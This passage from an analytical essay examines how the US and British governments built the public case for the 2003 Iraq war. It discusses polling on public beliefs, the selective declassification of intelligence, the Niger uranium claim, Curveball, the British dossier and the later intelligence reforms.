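He concedes that there is no evidence that officials had Riker's theory in mind, and they would not have needed it. But there is evidence that they planned the campaign as an exercise in persuasion. Katz (2017), in *When Democracies Choose War*, starts with Andrew Card, the White House chief of staff, telling a reporter why the campaign had waited until after the summer: "You don't introduce new products in August." Katz places wars on a scale from choice to necessity and argues that democratic leaders try to make a war look as necessary as they can. Stopping an attack on American cities looks far more necessary than protecting Kuwait. An intelligence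 official who supported the war told a journalist that there were other good arguments for removing Saddam, but that "you needed something that inspired fear."

### Was Saddam undeterrable?

The administration offered little argument for its view of Saddam and did not explain why he would ignore the certainty of American retaliation, even if he had a nuclear weapon. The most detailed case came from Kenneth Pollack, a former CIA analyst, in his 2002 book *The Threatening Storm*. It influenced moderates and liberals who did not trust the administration, and at least ten members of Congress cited Pollack in hearings to explain their support for war. Three years before the book, he had co-written an article arguing that there was no better alternative to containment.

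Pollack called Saddam "inadvertently suicidal" and relied mainly on seven decisions that he considered reckless. Kaufmann went through all seven.

| Decision | Pollack's reading | Kaufmann's reply |
|---|---|---|
| 1974: fighting the Kurds | Saddam assumed that Iran would stay out, then had to accept a humiliating peace. | Iran had been arming the Kurds since 1966. Saddam ended the crisis cheaply by giving up half of a border waterway. |
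| 1976: confronting Syria | He did not weigh the risks. | The main dispute was over Syria's damming of the Euphrates, and Iraq got its water back. |
| 1980: invading Iran | He made a colossal miscalculation. | Most of the major powers also underrated Iran, and several supported Iraq. |
| 1990: invading Kuwait | He was willing to fight the United States and expected to win. | American officials had told him that they had no obligation to defend Kuwait. |
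| 1991: burning Kuwait's oil wells | He defied a threat of nuclear retaliation. | The nuclear threat covered chemical attacks on troops, and he made none. |
| 1991: fighting on in Kuwait | He should have seen sooner that he would lose. | Many Western experts misjudged the war too, and by mid-February he was offering to withdraw. |
| 1993: plotting to kill former President George H. W. Bush | He ordered the assassination. | The evidence came mainly from two confessions, probably made under torture, and a disputed analysis of the bomb. |

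Kaufmann's reply is most persuasive on the Gulf War. In a letter of January 1991, George H. W. Bush warned Saddam that Americans would "demand the strongest possible response" to chemical or biological attacks, the destruction of oil fields, or terrorism. Pollack read this as a nuclear threat covering all three. But James Baker, the secretary of state who delivered the letter, later described the nuclear threat as covering only attacks on American forces with weapons of mass destruction, and nobody in Washington called for retaliation when the oil wells burned. Iraq did not use its chemical and biological weapons, although they were ready and it was losing the war.

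The reply is less reassuring on Iran and Kuwait. Kaufmann excuses both invasions because other governments shared Saddam's misjudgements or caused them. But a ruler who starts two ruinous wars in ten years by miscalculating is dangerous even if he is sane. Saddam miscalculated again in 2003. In *Ideology, Realpolitik, and US Foreign Policy*, a symposium on the causes of the war, Dawisha recounts that Saddam told his advisers to leave interpreting America to him, since it was his "specialty". His former foreign minister, Tariq Aziz, said afterwards that Saddam had thought a ground war would be too costly for the Americans to fight.

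All of these mistakes concerned whether Americans would send an army to the Middle East. It is much easier to judge whether they would retaliate for an attack on one of their own cities, and Saddam was cautious when he faced the nearest equivalent in 1991. His record therefore gave good reason to worry for his neighbours, which was the old question. Pollack's argument about nuclear weapons was also regional. He thought Saddam believed that a bomb would stop the United States from acting against him when he attacked another country in the Gulf. That was a serious argument for war, but the administration was making a different one.

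### What Americans already believed

The polls only partly support the idea that the campaign created the public's fears. Support for invading Iraq was 74 percent in November 2001, two months after the hijackings, and then fell until the campaign began. Kaufmann attributes the rise that followed, from about half of the public to 66 percent, to the campaign, and the timing is consistent with that.

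But the first figure, from before the administration began to argue for war, was 8 points higher than the last. Some of that early support was probably weak, because many people had not yet taken the idea of a full invasion seriously. In March 2002, 67 percent favoured air strikes on Iraq but only 46 percent favoured sending ground troops. Even so, September 11 alone had persuaded many Americans, and the campaign could be described as keeping that effect from wearing off.

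The beliefs behind the support were also in place early. *Misperceptions, the Media, and the Iraq War* (Kull, Ramsay and Lewis, 2003) cites a poll from August 2002 in which 55 percent thought that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction and another 39 percent thought it was trying to get them, so almost everyone already believed one or the other. Kaufmann reports that between 45 and 66 percent of Americans believed Saddam had helped the September 11 attackers. The earliest of the polls behind that range was taken on 19–21 August 2002, so at least 45 percent held the belief a few days before Cheney opened the public case.

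The size of this group depends heavily on the wording of the question. In one February 2003 poll, only 20 percent said Iraq was directly involved in the attacks, while 56 percent chose the weaker statement that it was working closely with al-Qaeda. In August 2003, 69 percent told the Washington Post that it was at least "somewhat likely" that Saddam was personally involved. But according to WorldPublicOpinion's *Misperceptions, the Media and the Iraq War*, when pollsters asked people to reach a conclusion that summer, still only 20 to 25 percent asserted direct involvement. Many Americans seem to have suspected Saddam without having decided that he was guilty. Kaufmann says the speeches "undoubtedly" explain why so many people believed it, which is too confident, because the speeches did not start the suspicion, though they may have sustained it.

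The belief that matters most for his theory is that Saddam would attack the United States. In late 2002, between 70 and 90 percent of Americans thought he would sooner or later do so with weapons of mass destruction. The earliest of those polls dates from mid-September 2002, when the campaign was already under way, and pollsters do not seem to have asked whether he could be deterred. It is therefore impossible to say how many people changed their minds because of the new question, and the example of the 100 voters depends on that number.

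Support for fighting without allies is the best evidence that something changed. The share of Americans who would invade even without the UN or allied help was 20 percent in June 2002, 45 percent in August and 55 percent in March 2003. But 25 points of that 35-point rise came before Cheney's speech, and some of the rise may reflect differences between the questions. As late as 24–25 February 2003, only 31 percent told CBS that Iraq was such a clear danger that the United States had to act at once, while 64 percent wanted to wait for UN approval. When Bush went ahead without it, a majority supported him. That looks like people rallying to a president at the start of a war, and it had little to do with the claims about weapons.

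### False beliefs and the news

Kull, Ramsay and Lewis worked at the Program on International Policy Attitudes, a polling centre connected with the University of Maryland. To find out whether people who supported the war were mistaken about the facts, they ran seven polls with the firm Knowledge Networks between January and September 2003, covering 8,634 people. The firm recruited its panel by dialling random telephone numbers and gave internet access to everyone who joined, so the sample could include people who were not already online.

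The main analysis used the last three polls, from June to September. The researchers chose three beliefs that were plainly false at the time:

- American forces had found weapons of mass destruction in Iraq.
- Clear evidence had emerged that Saddam worked closely with al-Qaeda.
- Most people in the world had favoured the war.

They did not count the prewar belief that Iraq had the weapons as a misperception, because the intelligence agencies had shared it.

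Sixty percent of the 1,362 people who answered all three questions held at least one of the false beliefs. Support for the war rose with the number of false beliefs they held. Among people with none, 23 percent thought going to war had been the best thing to do, compared with 53 percent of those with one, 78 percent of those with two and 86 percent of those with all three.

Kull and colleagues then checked whether this was only because Republicans were both misinformed and in favour of the war. They ran a regression, which estimates the effect of one factor while holding others constant, with eight other factors such as party, education, age and intention to vote for Bush. Having any of the three beliefs was the strongest predictor of support, with an odds ratio of 4.3, followed by intending to vote for Bush, at about 3. Multiplying the odds by 4.3 would raise a 23 percent chance of supporting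 the war to about 56 percent, so the ratio doesn't mean that support was 4.3 times as common.

The beliefs also varied with people's main source of news. Eighty percent of those who relied on Fox held at least one of the three, compared with 71 percent for CBS, 61 percent for ABC, 55 percent each for CNN and NBC, 47 percent for newspapers and magazines, and 23 percent for the public broadcasters NPR and PBS. The last figure is uncertain because only 91 people in the three polls named a public broadcaster. But the differences between audiences persisted after the researchers allowed for politics and education.

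Overall, people who followed the news closely were no better informed. Among Fox viewers, 80 percent of those who followed events in Iraq very closely wrongly thought that evidence of a close link between Iraq and al-Qaeda had been found, compared with 42 percent of those who did not follow events there at all. Among people who relied on print, the closest followers were less likely to believe this.

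These results may mean that Fox misinformed its viewers, or that people who already supported the war preferred Fox. People who liked Bush may also have assumed that the facts were on his side. Nyhan and Reifler (2021) cite these surveys as an example of how misinformation follows political preferences, and note that belief in the prewar weapons was closely tied to support for Bush. The regression controls for intention to vote for him, but it can't settle whether the belief or the support came first, because it compares different people at the same moment. Kull told reporters, as quoted in The Austin Chronicle's *Naked City*, that he could not assert that the misperceptions had created the support, although he thought support would probably have been substantially lower without them.

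Based on the survey's figures, support for the war would have been at most roughly 26 points lower without the three beliefs. Weighting the four groups by size gives overall support of about 49 percent, compared with 23 percent among people who held none of the beliefs. A fall that large would require the beliefs to have caused all of the difference, which they almost certainly did not.

Nobody could have believed in March 2003 that occupying forces had already found the weapons, so these beliefs also cannot explain why the war began. The January and February polls are more useful for that. In February, 58 percent of those who thought Iraq was directly involved in September 11 would have supported Bush in going to war without UN approval, compared with 25 percent of those who saw no connection between Iraq and al-Qaeda.

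### Evidence that the campaign persuaded few people

In *Going to War in Iraq* (2015), Stanley Feldman, Leonie Huddy and George Marcus think that the administration's campaign for war in the autumn of 2002 was much less successful than people remember. Republicans already supported a war before the campaign began and did not become more supportive, while Democrats and independents became more opposed as the administration pressed its case.

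*Going to War in Iraq* draws on its authors' own Threat and National Security Survey, which interviewed people after September 11, again around the congressional vote of October 2002, and after the invasion began. The book also uses Pew polls and the American National Election Studies, a long-running academic survey. Klotz, in a review with the same title, summarises how support changed over the two months before the vote. It held at around 80 percent among Republicans, may have slipped slightly among independents, and fell from perhaps 60 percent to 50 among Democrats.

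Feldman, Huddy and Marcus argue that politicians could not have caused the Democrats' change of mind, because Democratic leaders were sending mixed messages. They credit newspapers instead, and believe that local papers gave more space to doubts about the official claims. Among Democrats and independents with equal political knowledge, regular newspaper readers were substantially more opposed to the war than people who got their news from television.

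This contradicts political scientist John Zaller's influential theory of how leaders shape opinion. Brechlin, in *Book Review*, explains that in Zaller's theory, people who follow politics moderately are the easiest to persuade, because people who ignore it never hear the leaders' message and people who follow it closely have views strong enough to resist. Feldman and his co-authors found that the public could, to some extent, judge for itself by weighing a war's likely gains against its likely losses, at least when the press gave people the information to do so.

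The book's claim about newspapers is less well supported than its claim about opinion. Klotz points out that the statistical model explains who supported the war at one point in autumn 2002, not who changed their mind, although the book set out to explain that change. The model also does not link any particular newspaper to its readers' views. The book dismisses the internet in a sentence, although 35 percent of Americans were already using it for news at least once a week.

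Both this account and Kaufmann's may be right about the months they cover. Kaufmann describes a gradual rise from August to March but cites polls only from the start and end of that period. Feldman, Huddy and Marcus stop their main analysis in October. If both are correct, the rise came mostly in the winter, after the vote in Congress and closer to the start of the war. This is a problem for Kaufmann's claim about the public, because the administration made its most alarming new claims in September and October. If those claims had been winning people over, Democrats should have moved towards war, but some of the many who had been open to it in August moved away.

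Issue manipulation better explains what happened among politicians, because the new question divided Democrats in Congress. The campaign may also have mattered by keeping Republicans firmly behind the war and making opposition risky for everyone else. The shift in public opinion that Kaufmann attributes to the campaign was real but small, at about 16 points, and September 11 had already produced a larger majority than the campaign ever did.

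### Would there have been a war without the false claims?

The few polls that asked found only small minorities in favour of invading Iraq to free its people, promote democracy or safeguard oil. Public support for the war therefore required some belief in a threat. In April 2003, four-fifths of the war's supporters said that Iraq's connection with groups like al-Qaeda was a major reason for their view.

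The administration's exaggerations may not have been necessary for the war. In *Author's Response to H-Diplo*, Frank Harvey (2012) defended the thesis of his book *Explaining the Iraq War*, that Al Gore, the Democrat who narrowly lost the 2000 election, would probably have gone to war as well. Harvey was arguing against the view that a small group of hawkish advisers, the neoconservatives, caused the war. He reasoned that if the war could not have happened without them, it would not have happened under Gore.

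He argues that Iraq had preoccupied the Clinton administration, which bombed it in 1998 with Gore as vice president, and that no president could have ignored the lack of weapons inspectors there after September 11. Getting them back would have required a UN resolution and a credible threat of force, the course Bush took when he rejected the advice of his most hawkish officials and went to Congress and the Security Council. On this argument, Saddam would have misjudged Gore as he misjudged Bush, and each step would then have made the next harder to avoid, until war resulted.

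On this account, the tubes, the Niger uranium and the link with al-Qaeda hardly mattered. Harvey says that few legislators accepted the al-Qaeda claims and that none needed them to justify the October vote. Officials and legislators of both parties had for years described Iraq's weapons as a serious threat. He adds that public support for Bush rose sharply once he took the question to the UN. That fits the large majority who in June 2002 would support an invasion only with UN approval and allied help, but the rise is evidence of support for the president rather than for war.

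Gore's statement as a candidate in 2000 gives the thesis some support: "We have made it our policy to see Saddam Hussein gone." Dawisha, a specialist in Middle Eastern politics, found the case compelling but deferred to specialists on American intelligence.

The reviewer Richard Ned Lebow objected that politicians often do not do what they say they would. He also thought that the administration's constant efforts had produced the public's concern about Iraq, so that concern should not count as a pressure Gore would have faced. The August 2002 polls are evidence against this last point, because the concern was widespread before the main campaign. In the same symposium as Dawisha, John Ehrenberg argued that a test of whether the neoconservatives mattered should imagine a Bush administration without them, because replacing Bush with Gore changes the president, his party and all of his advisers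 at once. He added that even if Gore would have fought the same war, the neoconservatives could still have helped to bring about the one that happened.

Harvey is probably right that a President Gore would have confronted Iraq and demanded inspections, but his claim that Gore would then have invaded is much harder to accept. By early March 2003 the inspections that Gore would have demanded were under way. Hans Blix, who led UNMOVIC, the UN body responsible for chemical and biological weapons and missiles, had told the Security Council that Iraq was now cooperating actively and that disarmament could be finished in months. Harvey relies on momentum to explain the invasion, and momentum did exist, with an army waiting in the region and Blix's team still listing 175 pages of unresolved questions. But Bush had refused to give the inspectors more time partly because his officials claimed to know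 that the weapons were there and that Saddam could not be deterred. Without those two claims, another president could have kept the troops in place and let the inspectors continue, as 62 percent of Americans wanted in late February.

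## How did control of secret intelligence shape the debate?

Before 2003, American and British governments had seldom relied on secret evidence to argue for starting a war. In *War in Iraq*, the strategist Lawrence Freedman (2004) points out that they usually fought after something everyone could see, such as Japan's attack on Pearl Harbor or Iraq's seizure of Kuwait. He calls the prominence of intelligence assessments in the case against Iraq "really without precedent". The public could not check for hidden weapons itself, so it had to judge the claims largely from what the government chose to publish. Kaufmann lists this control of information second among his five causes and thinks it was probably necessary for the war.

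Only the White House has direct access to everything the intelligence agencies produce. Congress sees what the agencies send it. The president can declassify favourable passages at will, but a senator needs permission to quote unfavourable ones. Readers cannot tell what officials left out of the published passages, and if an outside expert objects, officials can answer that the expert has not seen the rest. In December 2002 the White House spokesman, Ari Fleischer, told reporters that the president would not speak so bluntly about Iraq's weapons unless he had a solid basis for it, and the reporters had no way to check.

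Government insiders can leak what they know, but serving analysts risk punishment and retired ones may go unheard. Kaufmann notes that far more leaks against the war came after the invasion than before it.

### The estimate and its public version

The agencies wrote the 93-page October estimate in about three weeks. On 4 October 2002, a week before Congress voted, the CIA published an unclassified paper that looked like a summary of it.

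The public paper was drafted before the secret estimate. Prados (2008), in *PR Push for Iraq War Preceded Intelligence Findings*, published a July 2002 draft with the same illustrations and much of the same argument. Prados, a historian and critic of the war, found that every change between the draft and the final paper strengthened the charges. Officials had merged the older paper with declassified parts of the estimate, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Key Revisions Were Made to CIA Document*, which reported the findings of the Senate Intelligence Committee's 2004 comparison of the secret and public texts.

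| Subject | Secret estimate | Public paper |
|---|---|---|
| Banned programmes | "We judge" that Iraq has continued them. | Iraq has continued them. |
| Chemical stocks | The agencies have "little specific information", but Iraq probably has at least 100 tons and possibly 500. | Iraq probably has a few hundred tons. |
| Biological agents | Iraq could deliver them by missile, sprayer or covert operative. | The same, with the addition "including potentially against the U.S. homeland". |
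| Drones | They are probably for biological agents, but Air Force intelligence disagrees. | They are probably for biological agents. |
| Aluminium tubes | The Energy and State Departments dissent. | Some "specialists" disagree. |

The last row comes from *WMD in Iraq*, in which the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank, compared the prewar claims with the evidence. Officials told the committee that they had removed "we judge" and "we assess" for "purely stylistic reasons", because the paper would represent the whole government. That is believable, but the change made opinions read as facts. Neither the CIA director, George Tenet, nor the official who oversaw the estimate could explain who had added the words about the American homeland.

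Kaufmann writes that the administration withheld forty "caveats or official dissents". The number seems to come from Carnegie, which counted forty caveats or conditions that public statements usually dropped. Fifteen of these were the word "probably". The public paper did keep some caveats. Formal dissents were far fewer but mattered more. Besides those in the table, they included the State Department's doubts about the main nuclear judgement and about the reports of uranium from Africa.

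The agencies had also graded their confidence, and the grades appear in the text that the Parliament of Australia's *A comparison of the Key Judgements of the NIE Document* reprints from the later release:

- *High confidence:* Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was continuing its programmes.
- *Moderate confidence:* it had no nuclear weapon yet but was likely to have one by 2007 to 2009.
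- *Low confidence:* when Saddam would use such weapons, whether he would attack the United States covertly, and whether he would share them with al-Qaeda if desperate.

Publishing this list would have weakened the claim that Saddam meant to attack Americans, because the agencies knew least about that. It would have made the claim that Iraq had chemical and biological stocks look stronger, though that claim was also false. Secrecy therefore can't explain why so many people believed in the stockpiles.

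One important caveat became public before the vote. On 8 October Senator Bob Graham, who chaired the intelligence committee, read aloud a letter from Tenet giving the CIA's judgement that Saddam was for now avoiding terrorist attacks on the United States, because exposure would give Washington a stronger reason for war. Congress authorised force by large majorities a few days later. The letter came late, and Carnegie thinks the CIA was trying to accommodate both its analysts' view and the White House's. Still, the vote counts against Kaufmann's view that the war depended on hiding such information.

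His argument about al-Qaeda is better supported. Abu Zubaydah, a captured al-Qaeda recruiter, told interrogators that the group's leaders had discussed working with Saddam and rejected the idea. The administration kept this secret while officials publicly linked Saddam and al-Qaeda.

The dissents stayed secret until 18 July 2003, when the White House released parts of the estimate to answer critics of the prewar intelligence. According to the National Security Archive (2006), a research group that collects declassified documents, Cheney's chief of staff, Lewis Libby, testified that Bush had authorised him to disclose similar information to a *New York Times* reporter ten days earlier.

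### Uranium from Niger

In February 2002 Cheney asked the CIA about a report that Iraq was buying uranium from Niger. The agency replied that the report came from a single foreign source and lacked crucial detail. It then sent a retired ambassador, Joseph Wilson, to Niger. In March he told the CIA that he had found no substance in the claim.

Prados shows that the CIA circulated Wilson's findings through routine channels but never briefed Cheney on them. Tenet later called the report unremarkable. Prados thinks the agency was reluctant to contradict the vice president, though the report was less conclusive than Prados suggests. A former prime minister of Niger had told Wilson that he took an Iraqi approach in 1999 to be about uranium, and some analysts read this as support for the claim that Iraq had sought uranium there.

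The uranium claim went into the October estimate, where the State Department's bureau called it "highly dubious" in an annex. That month the CIA had it removed from a speech Bush was to give in Cincinnati, so White House staff knew the agency had objections. But the CIA let the claim into a government fact sheet in December, and in his State of the Union address in January, Bush told Congress that the British government "has learned" that Saddam had recently sought significant quantities of uranium from Africa.

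Kaufmann, following press reports from July 2003, says that a White House aide, Robert Joseph, pressed a CIA official, Alan Foley, until Foley agreed that the British had at least reported the uranium story. The Senate committee's 2004 report contradicts him, finding that nobody at the CIA who cleared this speech had warned the White House that the story lacked credibility. The White House said in July 2003 that the sentence should not have been in the speech.

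Attributing the claim to Britain made the sentence narrowly defensible but hid the disagreement in Washington. Bush's listeners did not know that the CIA had removed the same claim from his last big speech on Iraq. They also could not examine the documents behind it, which the United States gave to the IAEA only in February 2003. This is the clearest case of secrecy protecting a false claim, because the inspectors recognised the documents as forgeries almost as soon as they received them.

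After Wilson made his findings public in July 2003, officials told reporters that his wife was a covert CIA officer. Kaufmann calls this a punishment, and some of the officials probably meant it as one. But the first source for the newspaper column that named her was Richard Armitage, Powell's deputy, who described his disclosure as a careless remark.

### Curveball and Powell's speech

Curveball, an Iraqi chemical engineer who had sought asylum in Germany, began telling German intelligence in early 2000 that Iraq had built truck-mounted factories for biological agents. The Germans sent nearly a hundred of his reports to the US Defense Intelligence Agency but would not let the Americans question him, so American analysts knew him mainly from written summaries. The only American official who met him before the war thought he had a hangover and came to doubt him.

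On 5 February 2003 Powell told the Security Council that an eyewitness had supervised one of the mobile factories and had seen an accident that killed twelve technicians. The eyewitness was Curveball. The pictures of the trucks that Powell showed were drawings based on informants' descriptions, though Kaufmann describes them as photographs. One of the three other sources Powell cited was an Iraqi major whom the Defense Intelligence Agency had labelled a fabricator in May 2002, but nobody checking the speech made the connection.

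The American who had met Curveball objected when he read the draft speech. A CIA colleague replied that the war would happen "regardless of what Curveball said or didn't say". Tyler Drumheller, who ran the CIA's European operations, said he warned Tenet by telephone the night before the speech. Tenet said he remembered no such warning.

Two trailers that American troops found after the invasion turned out to be for making gas for weather balloons. The CIA finally questioned Curveball in March 2004 and withdrew his reports that May. In 2011 he told *The Guardian* that he had invented the story.

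Kaufmann traces the claims about mobile laboratories to defectors linked to the Iraqi National Congress, an exile group that wanted Saddam overthrown, and Prados counts Curveball among them. The major who defected did come through that group, but the WMD Commission found no evidence that the group had coached Curveball.

The White House probably did not know that Curveball was unreliable, so it was not hiding this from the public. The secrecy that mattered here was within and between intelligence services. The Germans protected their source, the Defense Intelligence Agency passed on his reports without vetting him, and CIA officers failed to get their doubts about him to Powell. This case does not fit Kaufmann's picture of a White House that sees everything. Kerr reports that the Senate committee found a general failure by the agencies to explain their uncertainties adequately to policymakers,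 despite the estimate's caveats.

### What Hussein Kamel told the inspectors

Hussein Kamel, Saddam's son-in-law, had run Iraq's weapons programmes. He fled in August 1995 to Jordan, where UN inspectors questioned him. His defection led Iraq to hand over a mass of hidden documents. Cheney cited him in the August 2002 speech that opened the campaign, and Powell credited the defection with forcing Iraq to admit that it had made the nerve agent VX.

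Neither man mentioned the rest of the interview. Kamel had also told the inspectors that Iraq had destroyed its biological weapons after the Gulf War and had stopped making chemical weapons before that war for fear of American nuclear retaliation. *Newsweek* reported in late February 2003 that Kamel had described the destruction of the weapons, and a CIA spokesman flatly denied the report. The transcript reached a Cambridge academic and became public a few days later, less than a month before the invasion.

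The public should have heard that Kamel believed the weapons were gone, because officials had presented him as a trustworthy witness to Iraqi deception. His testimony was not proof, since he could not know what Iraq did after he defected in 1995 and he had reasons to play down what he had overseen. But the Iraq Survey Group later largely confirmed his account of the weapons' destruction.

### The Pentagon's own channel

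The United States was paying the Iraqi National Congress for intelligence, but CIA and Defense Intelligence Agency analysts kept rating the group's defectors as unreliable. According to Kaufmann, Rumsfeld responded by setting up the Office of Special Plans in the Pentagon. The office collected unverified reports, including the defectors' claims, and passed them directly to senior officials.

A raw report is what one informant told one officer. Before a report reaches a minister, analysts normally compare it with other evidence and ask what the informant has to gain. Officials who received raw reports from the Pentagon's office could quote alarming details that had not gone through those checks.

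Kaufmann treats several units under Douglas Feith, the undersecretary of defense for policy, as one. Prados distinguishes a Near East office, which pressed exiles' claims on the intelligence agencies, from a small group that reviewed reports on Saddam and al-Qaeda. Feith described the small group's task as preparing a briefing. In 2007 the Pentagon's inspector general found that Feith's office had circulated its own intelligence assessments, some of them inconsistent with the agencies' consensus. The inspector general called this inappropriate but not illegal.

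The ordinary intelligence channels were also unreliable. A later Senate report, which Prados quotes, found that false information from the exile group had supported key assessments by the agencies themselves.

### The British dossier

The mechanism did not require an American presidency, since it also appeared in Britain, where the prime minister depends on a majority in Parliament. Tony Blair's government published its own dossier on 24 September 2002. The Joint Intelligence Committee, which assesses intelligence for British ministers, was responsible for the text.

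According to the dossier, Iraq's military could deploy chemical or biological weapons within 45 minutes of an order. Blair repeated this in his foreword, and some newspapers took it to mean that Iraq could hit British bases in Cyprus. The original report was about battlefield munitions such as shells, which could not reach Cyprus, but the dossier did not explain this. British intelligence later withdrew the report.

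The Federation of American Scientists, a policy group, describes how Brian Jones, the chief weapons specialist on Britain's Defence Intelligence Staff, tried mostly without success to register his doubts. His superiors told his branch that a further secret report, which his analysts could not see, answered their concerns. Outsiders are often told that they would agree if they had seen all the intelligence, but in this case the government's own experts were told so. British intelligence withdrew that further report too, in July 2003.

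Officials also cut a qualification from a draft, which had described Saddam as prepared to use the weapons if he believed his regime was under threat. Blair's chief of staff, Jonathan Powell, objected that this wording supported critics who thought an attack would create the danger it was meant to remove. John Scarlett, who chaired the Joint Intelligence Committee, took the qualification out and later testified that a second look at the intelligence justified the change.

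The official Butler review of 2004 found no deliberate distortion in the dossier. It concluded, however, that the dossier had gone to "the outer limits of the intelligence available" and that leaving out the committee's warnings about thin evidence was a serious weakness. It also said the 45-minute claim should not have appeared without an explanation of which weapons it meant. The review judged the British claim about African uranium well founded because it rested on intelligence other than the forged documents. The Iraq Survey Group, however, found no evidence that Iraq had sought uranium abroad after 1991.

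The Iraq Inquiry, chaired by John Chilcot, reported in 2016. It found no evidence that Blair's office had improperly influenced the dossier's text, but it concluded that the government had presented the threat "with a certainty that was not justified". Blair had written in the foreword that the intelligence established his claims "beyond doubt", and the inquiry concluded that the Joint Intelligence Committee should have told him that it did not.

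Robin Cook, a former foreign secretary who resigned from the cabinet over the war, described the process as "a selection of evidence to support a conclusion". Neither inquiry's findings were that severe. The British case shows that the mechanism needs only an executive that controls the intelligence and wants to publish some of it. It can work without anyone ordering a falsehood if the drafters know the text's purpose.

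### Could the government have published the dissents safely?

Governments keep intelligence secret to protect sources and methods, meaning the people who supply information and the techniques used to collect it. One CIA source in Iraq was the foreign minister, Naji Sabri. According to Prados, he reported that the weapons did not exist. If the CIA had published his information in enough detail to identify him, Saddam would probably have killed him.

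This defence does not cover most of what the public paper left out. The Air Force argued that the drones were small and looked suited to reconnaissance. The Energy Department concluded that the tubes were probably not for the nuclear programme. Neither statement reveals a source. One passage of the State Department's dissent is more sensitive, because it refers to how the Iraqis had tested the tubes, which might have told Baghdad what Americans could observe. An editor could have cut those few words and kept the rest.

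The government's conduct also weakens the defence. Officials discussed the intercepted tubes on television in September 2002, and Powell played recordings of Iraqi officers' conversations to the Security Council. Playing the recordings exposed a method of collection far more directly than any dissent. In July 2003 the White House released the dissents while American troops were still searching for the weapons. Saddam's fall could have made sources less vulnerable, but the released dissents do not identify any.

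There is a better argument for keeping the agencies' admissions of ignorance secret. Disclosing that they had "little specific information" on chemical stocks would have shown Saddam that his concealment was working, which a government preparing for war might reasonably want to avoid. But the government could have said nothing about the stocks. By publishing a figure without saying how weak the evidence was, it misled its own citizens.

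### Reforms after Iraq

In 2004 Congress created a Director of National Intelligence to oversee the agencies and required someone in the new office to check analysis for objectivity. In 2007 the director issued Intelligence Community Directive 203, which requires analysts across the agencies to describe how reliable their sources are, explain their uncertainty, separate evidence from assumptions and consider alternatives. A companion directive on sourcing requires them to cite the reports they rely on.

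Publication also changed, at least for a time. Talking Points Memo, a political news site, reported that the director's office would publish the key judgements of a later estimate on Iraq's stability, and warned readers how much the public version had differed from the secret one in 2002. The office released the key judgements early in 2007 with an explanation of terms such as "we judge". That December it published an estimate that Iran had halted its nuclear weapons work in 2003. This undercut the administration's public warnings about Iran, so the office was not publishing only conclusions that helped the administration.

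The evidence that the standards improve analysis is much thinner. In *Better Together*, Alexandru Marcoci and colleagues (2019) had fifteen people use a scoring guide based on the directive to rate 64 reports on invented intelligence problems. Individual raters agreed poorly, and the ratings became reliable only when researchers combined several people's scores. The study did not test whether reports that score well are more often right, which is what matters most after Iraq.

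The standards also apply to analysts but not to politicians. A president can still declassify one paragraph of a careful estimate, and the directive does not require him to publish the dissent next to it.

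## Why could missing evidence not refute the worst case?

Inspections resumed in Iraq on 27 November 2002, giving the debate a source of evidence that the White House did not control. The inspectors could go almost anywhere, and they reported to the Security Council in public. The only banned weapons they found in nearly four months were some missiles that exceeded the UN range limit, yet officials became no less certain that Iraq had the other weapons.

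The officials' claims were hard to refute for two reasons. They were close to unfalsifiable, meaning that almost no obtainable evidence could count against them. If an empty search proves nothing, it cannot lower the estimated danger. They were also worst-case claims, which rely on how bad an outcome would be, with little about how likely it is. Even a lower estimate would hardly matter if a tiny danger were enough to justify war.

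### How an empty search became a bad sign

Bush (2002), in *Address to the United Nations General Assembly in New York City*, reminded delegates that Saddam had pursued banned weapons while inspectors were in the country. "Are we to assume that he stopped when they left?" he asked. He said that anyone who thought the danger smaller was hoping "against the evidence", and that trusting the regime was a "reckless gamble". He added that the world might be certain of an Iraqi nuclear weapon only when Saddam used it.

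Taken literally, the remark is about proving that Iraq had a bomb, and a state probably could hide a finished one. But if only an explosion can bring certainty, inspectors cannot settle the question beforehand. Bush also demanded, as a condition of peace, that Iraq disclose and destroy its banned weapons. If Iraq had none left, it could satisfy him only by proving that it had already destroyed them.

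Once the inspectors were at work, officials needed to explain why the inspections were not producing results. At a Pentagon briefing in January 2003, Rumsfeld suggested that the failure to find new evidence could be evidence that Iraq was not cooperating. On 6 March, in a press conference that Kaufmann cites, Bush said Iraq was moving its biological and chemical agents every 12 to 24 hours. If that were true, inspectors could find any number of sites empty and still not know whether Iraq had the agents.

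Officials did sometimes make claims that a search could test. Ten days into the invasion, Rumsfeld said of the weapons in a television interview, "We know where they are," and named the area around Tikrit and Baghdad. American troops soon controlled that area, and the claim proved false. The general claim that Iraq had the weapons was refuted only after an occupation.

### Why the suspicion was reasonable

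Iraq's past conduct had given analysts good reason for suspicion. It constantly obstructed attempts to disarm it in the 1990s, and its officials usually made concessions only when inspectors caught them cheating. Freedman observes that people who assumed Iraq had more banned weapons than it declared "were rarely proved wrong". For four years Iraq denied having a biological weapons programme, then admitted it in 1995. Jervis thought the analysts' basic conclusion reasonable largely because of this record.

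The nuclear record was also alarming. In August 1990 Saddam ordered a crash programme to take the highly enriched uranium out of the fuel for Iraq's two small research reactors and make one crude bomb from it. The outside world learned of this plan only in 1995. Bush told the UN that without the Gulf War, Iraq would probably have had a nuclear weapon by 1993.

In September 2002, Rumsfeld told the House Armed Services Committee that before the Gulf War, the best intelligence estimates had put Iraq at least five to seven years away from a nuclear weapon, and that "the experts were flat wrong". He took this to mean that experts who now thought Iraq was years away might be wrong again.

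Kaufmann answers that the earlier experts had been about right. The IAEA's inspections after the war showed that Iraq had been at least eighteen months, and probably four to five years, from making enough enriched uranium for one weapon. Kaufmann puts a finished bomb at 1996, about five years after the war, which is at the near end of the range Rumsfeld called wrong.

According to Kaufmann, the crash programme doesn't support Rumsfeld's argument. Inspectors accounted for all the reactor fuel after the war, so the plan had never got beyond paper. It may not have been feasible, and estimates of how long it would have taken range from eighteen months to four years. Bush's date of 1993 falls within that range, but his word "likely" was too strong. The plan also depended on a stock of highly enriched uranium, which inspectors removed, so a similar surprise in 2002 would have required material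 that Iraq no longer had.

Kaufmann is persuasive about the dates but too generous to the experts in calling their earlier assessments basically accurate. In *Cheaters Dilemma*, a 2023 lecture based on Iraqi and UN records, the political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer described a vast programme that had come much closer to success than most countries suspected. The IAEA had been inspecting Iraq before the war but missed this, and the embarrassment led the agency to rewrite its inspection rules. So Rumsfeld was right that outsiders had once overlooked a very large programme.

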